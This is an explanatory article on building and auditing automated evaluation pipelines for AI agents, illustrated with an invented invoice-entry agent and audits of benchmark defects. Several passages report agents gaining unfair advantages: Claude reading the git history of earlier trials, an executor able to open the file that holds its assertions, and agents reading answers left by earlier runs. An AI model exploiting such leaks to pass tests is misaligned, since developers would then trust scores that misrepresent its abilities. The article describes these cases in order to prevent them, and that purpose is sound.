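# Automated evaluation pipelines for AI agents: executor, grader, comparator and analyser sub-agents, and how they fail

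## The four roles in an automated evaluation pipeline

An automated evaluation pipeline is a set of programs and AI agents that test another AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. The executor is the agent that carries out the task. A grader checks the result against written criteria, a comparator compares it with another result and picks the better one, and an analyser explains the difference. A coordinator, which may be an ordinary program or itself an agent, starts the others, passes files between them and collects the results.

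Developers build these pipelines because they change their agents often and cannot reread hundreds of outputs after each change. Without a pipeline, a team hears from users that the agent feels worse and can only guess at the cause, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

In this invented example, a company has an agent that copies details from supplier invoices into a spreadsheet. Each task gives the agent a few PDF invoices, and the agent must add one row per invoice with the supplier, invoice number, date, tax and total. The company has rewritten the agent's instructions and wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. It runs each of 50 tasks three times with each version, for a total of 300 runs.

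### Why an agent is harder to test than a single answer

The text of a chatbot's answer to one question is usually enough to judge it. The invoice agent, however, opens files, reads them, writes cells and saves its work over dozens of steps, and an early mistake can affect later ones. If the agent misreads the date format on the first invoice, it may make the same error with every later date.

The agent also changes things outside the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but what matters is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An agent may also reach the goal in a way the test's author never considered. On a booking problem in the benchmark τ2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but it failed the test as written.

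Results also vary from one run to the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, using three models and two agent frameworks. The pass rate computed from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose. Much of this variation remained at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

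An agent's overall score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tests vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 test points five times. Its overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet 16 of the 32 points passed in some runs and failed in others, while 15 passed every time and one failed every time. Most of the variance came from whether the agent finished the work, and much less from the scores that model judges gave it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work across several business applications, attributes such variation to early choices, because two runs can diverge at each decision point and later steps widen the gap.

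Customers often need to know whether an agent will succeed every time. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 75% of them has about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row. One successful run on an invoice task is weak evidence that the agent will handle the next month's invoices correctly.

### Tasks, trials and graders

These difficulties make it useful to have separate terms for what the agent was asked to do, what it did and what it left behind. A *task* is one test case with fixed inputs and success criteria, such as five particular invoices and the spreadsheet to fill. A *trial* is one attempt at a task, so the invoice company has 300 trials. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. The *outcome* is the state of the files, database or other environment when the trial ends. The transcript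 may end with the agent saying it entered five invoices when the spreadsheet has only four new rows.

An *assertion* is a single statement about an output that a grader marks as pass or fail, for example "the total for invoice 1187 matches the PDF". A *rubric* is a written set of criteria that a grader uses to judge an output, and it may contain assertions, scales or both. The *baseline* is the version the developers compare a new one against, here the old instructions.

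Graders come in three kinds. A code grader is a program that compares strings, runs software tests or queries a database. It is fast and cheap, and it gives the same verdict every time, but it is brittle and may reject a correct "1250" because it expects "1,250.00". A model grader is a language model that reads the output and applies a rubric. It can handle free text and several acceptable answers, but it costs more than a code grader, its verdicts can change from run to run, and its developers need to calibrate it against human judgement. Human graders provide the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive, especially when the work requires an expert.

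Most pipelines mix code, model and human graders. In the invoice example, a program can compare the amounts, a model can judge whether the agent's note about an unreadable invoice explains the problem, and an accountant can read a sample of both. The company can then require an output to pass every grader, or weight the graders' scores and set a threshold. Anthropic recommends using code where it works, models where it doesn't, and people sparingly, to validate the other graders. In a pipeline of sub-agents (agents that a coordinator starts for one job each), "grader" normally means a model.

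Model grading began in 2023, when researchers started to put an output and some criteria into a single prompt and ask a language model for a verdict. MT-Bench used this method on pairs of answers, and G-Eval used it on one text at a time with explicit criteria. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a judge can read only what the prompt contains, while the decisive evidence from an agent run may be in a file, a database or a live web page. In 2024 Zhuge and colleagues proposed a judge that is itself an agent and examines each requirement separately. The documentation for Potato, an annotation tool, puts this judge's reported agreement with people at about 90% per requirement, compared with about 70% for a plain model judge. A later comparison by You and colleagues of five agentic judges on three benchmarks found uneven gains, though those benchmarks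 mostly measure preferences and give little credit for finding evidence.

### What each role receives and writes

Anthropic's skill-creator is the most fully documented pipeline with all four roles. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and skill-creator is a skill for writing and testing other skills. The invoice company's two sets of instructions could be two versions of a skill.

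Anthropic publishes the files in a public repository, and several other sites carry copies. skills.sh's *skill-creator* is a slightly adapted copy from early 2026, first seen there on 21 February. Public Agent Wiki's *skill-creator skill (anthropics/skills)* reproduces the main instructions, the comparator and the analyser as of 10 September 2026, and GitCode's *Grader Agent* has the grader's instructions in full. The copies may differ slightly from Anthropic's wording. The table follows the early 2026 design, in which each role had its own instruction file.

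| Role | Receives | Should not see | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | The skill's location, the task prompt, input files | The assertions, other trials | Output files, `transcript.md`, `metrics.json`, `user_notes.md` |
| Grader | Assertions, transcript, output folder | The executor's working context | `grading.json` |
| Comparator | Two outputs labelled A and B, the task prompt, assertions if there are any | Which version produced which output | `comparison.json` (numbered when several comparators vote) |
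| Analyser | The winner's identity, both skills, both transcripts, the comparator's verdict | No restriction | `analysis.json` |

The pipeline needs an executor because reading a skill does not show what an agent will do with it. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) scored 145 skills at Nvidia from their documents alone, once with about fifty fixed rules and once with a model judge. The two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.14, where 1 means identical order). Neither method could show whether an agent would find the skill when it needed it, or run the right script with the right arguments.

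Each executor starts in a clean context, with no memory of earlier trials or of the conversation in which someone wrote the skill. Anthropic's 2026 announcement of these features, *Improving skill-creator*, explains that material from one test can otherwise carry over into the next. In the early design, the executor leaves its output files, a count of its steps and tool calls, and a file of notes on anything it was unsure about or had to work around. In the invoice example, the notes might record that one scan was illegible and that the agent inferred the total from the tax.

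An executor that knows the assertions can satisfy them without doing the job properly. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with the same division of labour, in which the solver agent never sees the rubrics and a quality-assurance agent discards tasks whose wording reveals them. Skill-creator has weaker protection. Its prompt to the executor omits the assertions, but the folder layout in the early copy keeps `evals.json`, which contains them, inside the skill's own folder. An executor that knows the folder's location could open the file, so a careful coordinator would give it a copy of the skill without that file.

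The grader reads the transcript and output files, then marks each assertion (an "expectation" in skill-creator's files) as pass or fail, citing evidence. It is also instructed to criticise the assertions themselves, because passing a weak assertion creates false confidence. The grader runs as a separate agent so that the work is not graded in the same context that produced it.

Designers choose how far to take that separation. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's agent platform in which a writer agent receives the task description, and a grader receives the rubric and the finished document but never the writer's reasoning. The grader in skill-creator does read the executor's transcript, as does the verification agent that Shaposhnikov and colleagues use. The transcript lets the grader confirm how the executor worked, such as whether it ran the skill's script,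 but also exposes the grader to the executor's own account of its success. The skill-creator grader can also tell which version it is grading, because it receives the path to the outputs, which sit in folders with names such as `with_skill` and `without_skill`.

The comparator looks for differences in quality that the assertions miss. For example, two spreadsheets may both pass every check even though only one has consistent dates and clear headings. The coordinator randomly labels the outputs A and B and keeps the key in a separate file. The comparator receives neither the skills nor the transcripts. It writes its own rubric for the task, scores both outputs and chooses A, B or a tie, using the assertions only as secondary evidence.

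The analyser learns which version won only after that verdict. It then reads both skills and both transcripts, looks for the instructions or scripts that made the difference, and proposes changes to the losing skill in order of priority. Because it knows the result before it starts reading, it can find plausible reasons for a win that was due to luck. The analyser also reads the pooled results of many trials and notes patterns that averages hide, such as an assertion that passes whether or not the agent has the skill. Under Anthropic's instructions, it must not suggest improvements during this second task, and it outputs a list of observations.

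### From a pass rate to an improvement cycle

The shortest useful pipeline has only an executor and a grader. The invoice company would run its 300 trials, grade each one, and compare the pass rates under the old and new instructions. The benchmark mode in skills.sh's copy works this way. It runs every task three times per configuration, always includes a baseline without the skill, and passes the pooled results to the analyser for notes.

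The baseline matters because a capable model may do well without the skill. Kevin and colleagues ran 947 pairs of trials with and without a skill, keeping the model, workspace and grading the same. The skill raised the combined score in 72.8% of pairs and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other 27.2%. They also list skill-creator among the tools that do not measure this added value. That seems too harsh, because the early copy's benchmark mode always runs the baseline and the September copy reports the difference in pass rate.

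An improvement cycle needs all four roles. In the early 2026 copy it runs as follows.

1. The coordinator saves the existing skill as version 0 and starts three executors in parallel on a task.
2. A grader marks each run. If it finds the assertions too lax, the coordinator tightens them and runs the tests again, without waiting for the user's approval.
3. From version 1 onward, comparators judge the new version's output against that of the best version so far. Two votes for the same side decide the matter, and otherwise the result is a tie.
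4. The analyser explains the result and suggests changes.
5. The coordinator records the result in `history.json`, copies the best version (which need not be the latest), applies the suggestions and begins again.

The cycle ends when time runs out, the skill reaches its target, two rounds bring no significant improvement, or the user stops it. Nobody has to read an output before the final report. Where the software cannot start sub-agents, one agent performs all the roles in turn, with one run per version and no blind comparison. The instructions describe the results of this method as "directional, not definitive".

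By September 2026 Anthropic had reorganised the pipeline around the user's review. The copy at Public Agent Wiki lists instruction files for the grader, comparator and analyser but none for the executor, which is now a sub-agent with a prompt of a few lines. For each task the coordinator starts a run with the skill and a baseline run at the same time, and drafts the assertions while they work. After grading, it opens a viewer where the user reads the outputs and types comments, which guide the next revision. The rounds continue until the user is satisfied, has no more complaints or sees no real progress. Blind comparison is now described as optional and unnecessary for most users.

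An automatic loop remains only for revising the short description Claude uses to decide whether to load a skill. The program tries twenty sample requests, three times each, and keeps the description that does best on requests it held back from revision. This loop is much easier to trust than one that depends on a model's opinion of a document, because whether a skill loaded is a yes-or-no fact that needs no judge.

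Agent Skills, the official site for the skill format, gives a good argument for having a person in the main cycle. Assertions check only what somebody thought to write down, but a reader may notice that an output is technically correct and misses the point. One drawback of the change is that the viewer shows the previous round's output alongside the new one. The reviewer therefore knows which is which and may favour the version they have just helped to write, a bias that blind comparison is meant to prevent. Removing the executor's file also left the instructions inconsistent. The new starting prompt asks only for output files, but the analyser's instructions still require a transcript of each run, which the coordinator must find some way to supply.

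### False passes and false fails

Every arrangement of the roles depends on the grader's verdicts, but the grader can mark a failing output as passing (a *false pass*) or a good output as failing (a *false fail*). Suppose an accountant at the invoice company checks all 300 spreadsheets by hand and compares the results with the grader's.

| | Good output | Failing output | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
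| Grader passes it | 190 | 20 (false passes) | 210 |
| Grader fails it | 10 (false fails) | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, here 190 of 200, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 80 of 100, or 80%. hamel.dev's *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, a set of instructions for building and auditing evaluations, uses the same two measures to check model judges against human labels. It calls them the true positive rate and true negative rate, where "positive" means a pass.

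The grader in the table reports a pass rate of 70%, which is close to the true rate of about 67% only because its errors partly cancel. It misjudged 30 spreadsheets, and 20 of those would put wrong figures into the company's accounts. Overall agreement can also mislead. If the agent improved until 95% of its spreadsheets were good, a grader that passed everything would agree with the accountant 95% of the time but never catch a bad spreadsheet. Its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero.

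## Writing tasks and pass criteria

Some false passes and false fails come from mistakes in the task or its assertions. If a task leaves out a requirement, or an assertion checks the wrong thing, even a grader that applies the criteria correctly will return the wrong verdict. Running more trials does not help, because the same mistake affects every trial.

### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Developers can draw these tasks from their manual pre-release checks, the bug tracker and support requests. They should start with the failures that hurt users most. A set this small is enough at first because changes to an agent early in development tend to have large effects. The invoice company might begin with a credit note that the agent entered as a positive amount, an invoice in two currencies and a scan that cut off the last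 line.

In Public Agent Wiki's copy of skill-creator, the coordinator is instructed to start with only two or three prompts of the kind a real user would type, show them to the user, and expand the set once the skill works. Two or three tasks can reveal that a skill is broken but are too few to show that a new version scores five points higher.

The set should also include cases where a behaviour should not occur. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, the team wrote some questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, a model that searched for almost everything would have scored well. The invoice agent's tasks could include a delivery note that resembles an invoice, or a second copy of an invoice already in the spreadsheet. The agent should not add a row for either.

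An agent that does nothing also adds no row, so it can pass without doing any work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured this problem on τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark that preceded τ2-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

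τ2-bench, the successor, still has this flaw. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran an empty attempt on 146 of the benchmark's airline and banking tasks, and it earned full marks on 23. Task authors can avoid this by also requiring some sign of the right decision. For example, the invoice task should require the agent to leave the spreadsheet alone and report that the document is a duplicate.

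### Stating every requirement

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work. Anthropic describes a defect in which a task asks for a script without specifying a file path, but the tests check for it at a particular path. An agent could write a correct script, save it elsewhere and fail.

A worse case comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. According to Anthropic, the instructions in several METR tasks were to reach a stated score threshold, but the grading required the agent to exceed it. Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better, which is the opposite of what most developers want to select for.

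*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a usable rule that everything an agent needs in order to pass must be in the prompt, the supplied files or standard domain knowledge. An agent that runs out of time because it chose an inefficient strategy has failed fairly. If the tests require an internal structure that the prompt doesn't specify, the task is defective. Standard domain knowledge includes the fact that a credit note reduces the amount owed, but not the company's preference for writing dates with the year first.

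An author can also state too much and give the solution away. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a benchmark of long programming tasks and often had to decide how much an instruction should state. Their instructions must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. In one task, agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repaired instruction states that the suffix is removed. Another instruction had named the exact block of code to change, and the repaired version describes only which error the program should raise.

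### Getting two experts to agree

Anthropic considers a task clear if two experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves.

The τ2-bench booking task mentioned earlier fails this test. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the grader expected the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one. At other times it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin class, which allows changes, and then moved the flight. Anthropic's guide calls this a better solution for the user, but Anthropic's system card for the model says it conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. Two airline managers might also disagree about whether the agent should pass. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of changing the flight, the behaviour stopped.

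On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other faults in setup and grading, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, a gap of about ten points that the faults had hidden. Anthropic made these corrections after studying how its own model failed, so they may suit that model better than others.

Having experts do a task is a stronger check on it than asking for their opinion. Dan and colleagues gave each repaired instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The invoice company could similarly have an accountant fill in the spreadsheet from the prompt alone, then run the grader on the result.

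### Reference solutions and near misses

A reference solution is a known-good output that passes every grader. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. A reference solution is useful when every agent fails because, according to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many trials with current models usually points to a broken task.

A grader that passes everything will pass the reference solution too, so the author also needs outputs that should fail. Zhang and colleagues built a set for each of their 146 τ2-bench tasks:

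- the reference solution, which must pass
- an empty attempt, which must fail
- near misses, made by removing one step or shifting one value slightly, which must fail
- harmless variants, such as the reference solution with an extra lookup that changes nothing, which must pass

The official graders classified every output correctly on 89 of the 146 tasks. On another 33, they rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss, and they rejected 53% of near misses on average. An agent that skipped one required step on those 33 tasks would pass about half the time. On the remaining 24, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so comparing databases cannot distinguish it from an empty attempt. None of the graders rejected a harmless variant.

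The same method exposed gaps in the hand-written checks of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. On 36 of 106 tasks, the reference solution still got full marks after Zhang and colleagues removed one block of its changes. Near misses are easy to make once a reference solution exists, but a grader that rejects all of them may still accept a kind of mistake that nobody thought to include.

### What makes an assertion discriminating

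An assertion is *discriminating* if it passes when the work is right and fails when the work is wrong. Suppose the invoice agent must enter five invoices in a spreadsheet, and invoice 1187 shows 1,000.00 plus 250.00 tax, for a total of 1,250.00. The agent enters 1,000.00 in the total column, so the company will underpay its supplier. The assertion "a spreadsheet exists" still passes, but "each total equals the total on its invoice" fails.

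The table applies three assertions to six possible outputs.

| Output | A spreadsheet exists | The totals add up to the right sum | There is one row per invoice, and each total equals the total on its invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five invoices correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| All correct, rows in a different order | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1,000.00 entered for invoice 1187 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
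| Totals of two invoices swapped | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Headings but no rows | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| No file | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The middle assertion misses the swapped totals, even though it looks strict. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in Agents' Last Exam, a published benchmark of professional work. One of its graders compared five overall counts but didn't check which customer each transaction belonged to, so an output that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" received full marks.

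The strong assertion needs both parts. Without "one row per invoice", a sheet with no rows would pass because it contains no wrong total. A careful author would also check that last month's rows have not changed, since Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to touch.

Pass criteria can just as easily be too strict. A check that "Cell E12 contains 1,250.00" would reject a correct sheet with its rows in another order. Anthropic warns in particular against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because that would fail an agent that reached the goal another way. Zhang and colleagues' rule is to make each check as loose as possible while it still separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

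An assertion can reliably detect wrong outputs without showing which of two versions of an agent is better. If the old and new instructions both produce correct totals every time, the assertion about totals passes in all 300 trials. It is still worth keeping because a later revision might break the totals.

### The grader's criticism of the assertions

Weak assertions are hard to notice because they pass, and catching them is part of the grader's job in skill-creator. GitCode's copy of the instructions lists what it should flag:

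- an assertion that passed but would also pass for a clearly wrong output, such as a check of a file's name but not its content
- an important outcome, good or bad, that no assertion covers
- an assertion that the grader cannot verify from the available outputs

In the instructions' sample report, the grader criticises the assertion "The output includes the name 'John Smith'". A document with invented contents could pass by including the name, so the grader suggests checking that he appears as the main contact, with the phone number and email address from the input. It also reports wrong phone numbers that no assertion caught. The grader should raise only points that the author would call a "good catch".

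To find such gaps, the grader also extracts claims from the transcript and output files and checks them, whether or not an assertion mentions them.

The list covers assertions that are too lax, missing or impossible to check, but it omits assertions that would reject a good output, which models often write. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write graders for Terminal-Bench tasks without seeing any attempt at them, and the graders from their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Skill-creator probably runs the same risk, because its coordinator drafts assertions while the first trials are still running, and its test file holds a description of the expected result instead of a worked solution.

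The instructions also make verdicts ambiguous, because they tell the grader to fail an output that technically satisfies an assertion if the underlying result is wrong. One grader could fail "a spreadsheet exists" because a total is wrong, while another reads the assertion literally and passes it. The rule may catch a bad output, but rewriting the assertion is safer, provided the team then regrades the earlier versions against the new wording.

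### How often published tasks are defective

Benchmark authors usually have more time and reviewers than a product team, but their tasks still contain many errors. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, then used their findings to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The first part covers whether an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test, the second whether a passing grade means success, and the third how results and known weaknesses are reported.

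They then scored ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the flaws they found. Seven benchmarks had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading and all ten had gaps in reporting. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random tests varied the numbers but not the shape of the data. OSWorld understated one agent's score on browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed since the checks were written.

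The best-known correction was to CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to grading bugs and unclear tasks and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The benchmark's maintainers separate these causes in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Changing the scaffold alone raised the score to 78%, and correcting nine tasks added the other 17 points. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the scaffold rather than from changes to the tasks or their grading.

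The grading bug is easy to reproduce by accident. The maintainers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so tiny rounding differences counted as errors. In Anthropic's example, an answer of 96.12 failed because the expected answer was 96.124991. The maintainers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

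All of those corrections raised the score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) later examined passes as well as failures. It found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts among the 45 original tasks, such as reading the answer from a file left by an earlier run. A team that investigates only failures will miss the false passes. Few of these faults were visible when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored about 20% and seldom got far enough to expose them.

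Expert review before release does not prevent such errors either. Three software experts had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. A further team rechecked every issue they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

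- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation and so rejected working solutions. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description had not asked for. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

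The 59.4% defect rate applies to problems that were hard for a strong model, so it overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems had no defects, about 16% of the 500 would be defective. Hidden requirements also give an advantage to a model that was trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning for one of them it recalled, from the software's release notes, a parameter that the problem didn't state.

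OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the same tasks (66%). Their figure is higher partly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files, but unstated requirements alone accounted for 141.

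Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and tests for exploits before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of those, the instruction and the test disagreed. One test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction did not mention. Repairing the defects changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points and moved some agents by up to three places, although the overall ranking of 19 agents stayed almost the same (correlation 0.958). That stability is of little help to a team comparing two versions of its own agent, because the difference it wants to detect is often smaller than 12 points.

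Models can do much of the searching in such audits. In Buchanan and colleagues' audit, agents flagged 71.4% of the tasks that the maintainers later repaired, but 43% of the agents' flags led to no repair. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents named tests that check too little as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for human engineers. Skill-creator's grader is meant to catch this kind of weakness, so a person should still read the assertions.

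### Qualities that resist pass or fail

Some qualities cannot be broken down into true-or-false statements. Public Agent Wiki's copy of skill-creator recommends test cases for skills with outputs that anyone can verify, such as file conversion and data extraction, but says that skills for writing style or art often do not need test cases. It also warns against forcing assertions onto work that needs human judgement.

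The company wants the invoice agent's notes on unreadable scans to be helpful. Helpfulness is hard to grade, so somebody writes the criterion "the note contains the word 'illegible' and has fewer than 30 words". The note "Scan illegible, total entered as 0" passes, though it records a false amount. The note "The last digit of the total on invoice 1190 is cut off, so I left the cell blank; please ask the supplier" fails because it lacks the required word. The pass rate would be exact but would not measure helpfulness, and an agent revised to raise it would write worse notes.

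Part of a note's quality can usually be written as an assertion. A grader can check that the note names the right invoice and the missing field, and that the agent did not invent a value. Judging whether the note would help a busy clerk takes a clerk or a side-by-side comparison of two notes. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar rule to their generated graders. If the available evidence cannot settle a requirement, the grader must declare it unchecked and not invent a criterion for it.

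Research reports are even harder to grade, because experts may disagree on whether a report is comprehensive, and a quick market scan needs to cover less than a review before an acquisition. Anthropic suggests listing the key facts that a good answer must include and checking that the agent's sources support its claims. A report can pass both checks even if its most important finding appears only on the last page.

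## Running the agent under test

Once the tasks are written, the coordinator can start the trials. The invoice company wants any difference between its old and new versions to come from the instructions, so everything else about the two sets of trials has to match. Faults at this stage are easy to miss because a half-filled spreadsheet looks the same whether the agent misread an invoice or its machine ran out of memory.

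### A clean start for each trial

Each trial needs a clean context. Otherwise the agent can reuse something it worked out in an earlier test, such as a date format, and do better than it would on a customer's first attempt.

On Claude.ai, where skill-creator cannot start sub-agents, the agent that wrote the skill also tests it. It can fill gaps in the instructions from memory, so a skill with a missing step may still pass. The copy of skill-creator at Public Agent Wiki relies on the user's review to compensate.

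The environment must also be clean, with no files, database changes or cached data left over from earlier trials. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history of previous trials. Git stores successive versions of a project's files, so Claude could see work from those trials.

Leftovers can also lower a score. If the first invoice trial leaves five rows in the spreadsheet, the agent in the second may mistake the invoices for duplicates and add nothing. In both cases the results depend on the order of the trials. A team can check for this by running the same tasks in a different order, or by searching the transcripts for files the task did not supply.

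For the invoice agent, a reset means a new container (an isolated software environment with its own files) and a fresh copy of the spreadsheet. Agents that work on live systems need much more. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a startup whose agent repairs server infrastructure. To test it properly, the team had to simulate a cluster of servers, fill it with realistic data, reproduce past incidents and build a way to rewind the whole system.

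Skill-creator starts its sub-agents with separate contexts, but its instructions do not require separate file systems. The outputs of both versions sit in neighbouring folders, so an executor could open the other version's outputs. Like the grader, it can also infer from the folder names which version it is handling. A careful coordinator would give each executor an isolated folder with a neutral name and sort the results afterwards.

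### Starting both versions together

Skill-creator's coordinator starts the new version and the baseline in the same turn so that they finish at about the same time. The more important benefit is that both run under similar conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model service slows down under heavy traffic, though Anthropic did not measure this formally. If the invoice company tested its old instructions on a quiet Sunday and its new ones on Monday morning, extra timeouts could make the new ones look worse.

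Reusing an old baseline carries the same risk, because the model or a tool may have changed since. Skill-creator therefore reruns the baseline in every round.

The baseline executor must also run with the correct setup, either the old version of the skill or no skill. When the coordinator improves an existing skill, it first copies the old version and directs the baseline executor to that copy. If it skips this step, both executors may run the new version and their scores will barely differ. If the baseline is meant to have no skill but the skill is installed on the machine, Claude might load it from the list of available skills. Either mistake makes a useful change look worthless. The transcripts show these mistakes because they record which skill files each executor opened.

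Starting all 300 invoice trials at once would make them compete for memory and access to the model, and many could fail together. Ten failures caused by one overloaded machine are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The usual sign of overload is a group of failures on unrelated tasks that ran on the same machine or started at the same time.

A sensible compromise is to start the two versions of each task as a pair, limit how many pairs run at once, and spread the pairs over several days. Both versions then run under similar conditions, and no single bad hour determines the result.

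### The same model and tools as in real use

A test predicts an agent's performance in use only if the test setup is like the deployed one, including the scaffold. The scaffold accounted for most of Opus 4.5's improvement on CORE-Bench. If a company tests its agent through a simplified scaffold, the results are for a different agent from the one it deploys.

When skill-creator revises a skill's description, it follows this principle by using the same model as the user's current session. Its main test is less realistic because the prompt gives the executor the skill's location, which an ordinary user would not do. The test therefore shows how well the skill works once loaded, but not whether the agent would load it unprompted.

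A defect in the evaluation harness, the software that runs the tests, can favour one agent even when both run under identical conditions. Marius Buleandra of Anthropic compared two models on an evaluation of an AI data analyst, and the newer model scored nine points higher. He prepared to send the result to Anthropic's research team as evidence of a real gain, but then read the transcripts and found that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once he repaired it, much of the gain disappeared.

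This account comes from Arize, which sells evaluation tools and reported a talk Buleandra gave at its event. It omits what the defect was and how much of the gain remained. A harness that failed on very long query results, for example, would produce this pattern. More trials would not have exposed the error, because the newer model's habit was consistent. Reading the two models' transcripts side by side exposed it, and a team should do the same for any task where the verdict changes between versions.

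### Memory limits and machine failures

The machine that runs the agent can change its score by several points. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Under the strictest setting, each container received exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark specifies for the task, and the system shut it down as soon as it used more. The loosest setting had no cap, and the score was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest.

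Raising the resource limit had two separate effects. Up to three times the specified resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the agents that had crashed were not heading for a correct solution anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4 points, because the agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

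One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data science software, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others implement the mathematics with the language's standard library, which works under both tight and loose limits. The memory setting therefore affects which AI model looks more capable.

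The effect depends on the task. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and found that five times the baseline amount raised the score by only 1.54 points. It recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher hard limit for each task, and publishing both. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until both results have documented and matching configurations. A product team can simply use the limits that its customers' agents will have.

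Some trials fail because of infrastructure problems before the agent has had a fair chance at the task. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI reported o3 and o4-mini results on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. Leaving problems out can bias a score if the ones that are hard to run are also hard to solve.

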